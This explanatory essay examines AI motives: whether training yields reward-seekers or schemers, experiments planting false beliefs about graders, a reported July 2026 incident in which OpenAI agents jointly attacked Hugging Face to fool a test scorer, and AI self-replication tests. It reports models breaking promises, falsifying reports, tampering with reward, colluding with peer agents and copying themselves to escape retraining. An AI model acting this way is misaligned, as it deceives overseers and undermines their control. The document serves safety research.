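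Only one copy would have to reach a dangerous conclusion. If a company runs a million separate sessions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an ambitious long-term goal, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. A copy with such a goal would have a reason to pass it on through shared notes, messages or later training, because more workers would help achieve it, whereas a copy that cares only about its present score would not. Mallen's example of a trait spreading this way is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

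Outsiders could also exploit AIs with small aims. Anyone who can credibly promise a fitness-seeker its reward can try to turn it against its developers, and an ambitious AI could make that promise to its less ambitious copies.

The behavioural selection model predicts which motives training will strengthen, but not how reflection or ideas from other AIs might change them. Mallen accepts that this is a major gap and that reflection might be the main source of AI motives. Similarly, evolution explains why people want status or children, but much of what a particular person wants comes from culture and from thinking about how to live.

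### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, who worked on the theorems about power-seeking, argued in 2022 that training with reward doesn't generally produce an agent that wants reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those are usually about something other than reward.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish nearby, pick it up". If the robot comes to care about rubbish and later discovers what the button does, it has a reason to leave the button alone, much as Omohundro's chess machine has a reason not to raise its own count of wins.

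On this view, we can't tell whether the robot will care about reward or about binning rubbish just from the fact that training selects for high reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it bins some rubbish, training selects just as strongly for binning rubbish.

This is a good objection to the idea that reward must become the goal, which some writers had treated as true by definition, but it is weaker against the idea that reward *might* become the goal. Part of the argument was that an agent would form other values long before it learned what reward was. But language models have already read about reward, and about AIs that crave it, by the time reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

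Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce an AI whose main goal is the reward signal. He would consider himself proved wrong only if an AI preferred reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also interfered with the signal itself. Writing code that tricks a faulty test doesn't count, because an AI could do that out of habit. In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave a Claude model increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. The model altered its own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

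### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An AI that aims to please its users and one that aims to please its grader act alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewarded and checked whether their behaviour changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

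Telling a model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, recognised the test and wrote its code the way users were said to like. The team instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't just imitate behaviour they had read about.

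Both copies were then given a task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but they could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The team ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that was meant to improve ability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
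|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the early version of the model would break a promise, and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The late version mainly gives more weight to the grader, rather than to authority in general or to everything it reads. To check this, the team invented conflicting preferences about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and attributed them to pairs of authorities drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more and more over four stages of training. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the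 other authorities.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by altering the tests. In one of the style experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 afterwards. The average shift for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, rose only from 2 to 15 points.

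In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit flawed training tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Højmark and colleagues report that telling a model during training that the exploit is allowed can partly prevent this. If so, what a model learns from cheating depends on both the reward and whether the cheating goes against what its developers seem to want.

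These results show that a model's beliefs about a grader can drive its behaviour, which a fixed habit of passing tests wouldn't explain. They don't meet Turner's standard, because the models did what they thought the grader wanted but didn't seize control of the reward. They also don't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, since both would please the grader for as long as it mattered.

They also don't show a single, settled motive. The trend was strong in some coding tests and weak or uncertain in others. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in about 30% of cases and acted to satisfy it in about 40%. All the o3 results come from one training run, and mostly from short tasks, but newer models show similar signs. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found traces of awareness of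 a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes in which neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

### What the agents in the July 2026 incident wanted

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

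According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and were already confident that no legitimate solution existed.

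The agents also believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but OpenAI had included no such check. The agents put enormous effort into satisfying a grader they had mostly imagined, which fits the finding that even false beliefs about a grader can drive behaviour.

But some agents risked ruining their own task to get information for the group, which an AI that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. This may be partly because many already expected to be disqualified, and other agents urged them to help because they had nothing to lose. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

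The agents worried about how their actions would look to the scorer, but hardly at all about their written reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read. This looks more like habit than planning. OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so METR suggests that the agents may have learned in training that scorers ignore it. A mixture of reward-seeking, loyalty to other agents and leftover habits seems to describe them better than any one of the three alone.

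The evidence has limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them, and they describe this AI as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may not show everything that caused its behaviour. The investigators also didn't study how training produced these motives, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents were taking a test, after training that consisted largely of scored tasks. An AI working for years without being scored might behave quite differently.

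### Able to copy themselves, but inclined to?

Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves have had different results, partly because their standards differ. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported the first evidence that AI systems could complete the whole process by themselves. *RepliBench*, also from 2025, divided the process into 86 tasks, which covered getting resources, copying a model out of its owner's control, setting it up elsewhere and keeping it running for long periods. The five leading models tested succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly, but they did not yet pose a credible threat.

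*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) also required copies to last and to work in different computing environments. The models tested had serious problems, including trouble keeping track of context. So a system that can make one working copy in a laboratory may still be far from sustaining a population of copies.

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI models could break into vulnerable computers on a network and install working copies of a model there. Two versions of Qwen, a freely downloadable Chinese model, copied themselves, the larger in 6% to 19% of attempts and the smaller in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were copying Qwen rather than themselves.

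Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described the models as copying themselves, which is accurate only for Qwen. To copy themselves, Claude and GPT-5.4 would also have had to obtain their own weights, the numbers in a trained network, which their makers keep private.

A copy could repeat the process on another computer. At a 33% success rate, it would need about three attempts on average to make one more copy, and at 6%, about seventeen. A population of copies would grow only if each made more than one copy before somebody shut it down. This would probably be harder on real networks with active defenders than it was in the test.

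None of these tests shows that a model would copy itself unasked. In Palisade's experiment, each copy received the original's weights and instructions, so it had the same assignment. Whether an AI would copy itself without being told to depends on its motives. A reward-seeker has no reason to make copies unless it expects a reward for them, and an AI that wants to be deployed would risk being withdrawn if its developers found out it had copied itself. A schemer has a better reason, because a copy outside the company could pursue its goal even if the developers later retrained or replaced the original.

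People could also set an AI to copy itself. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts say they worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control on its own. An AI that criminals released to copy itself wouldn't need to want to multiply, although selection among the copies could later favour those that behaved as if they did.
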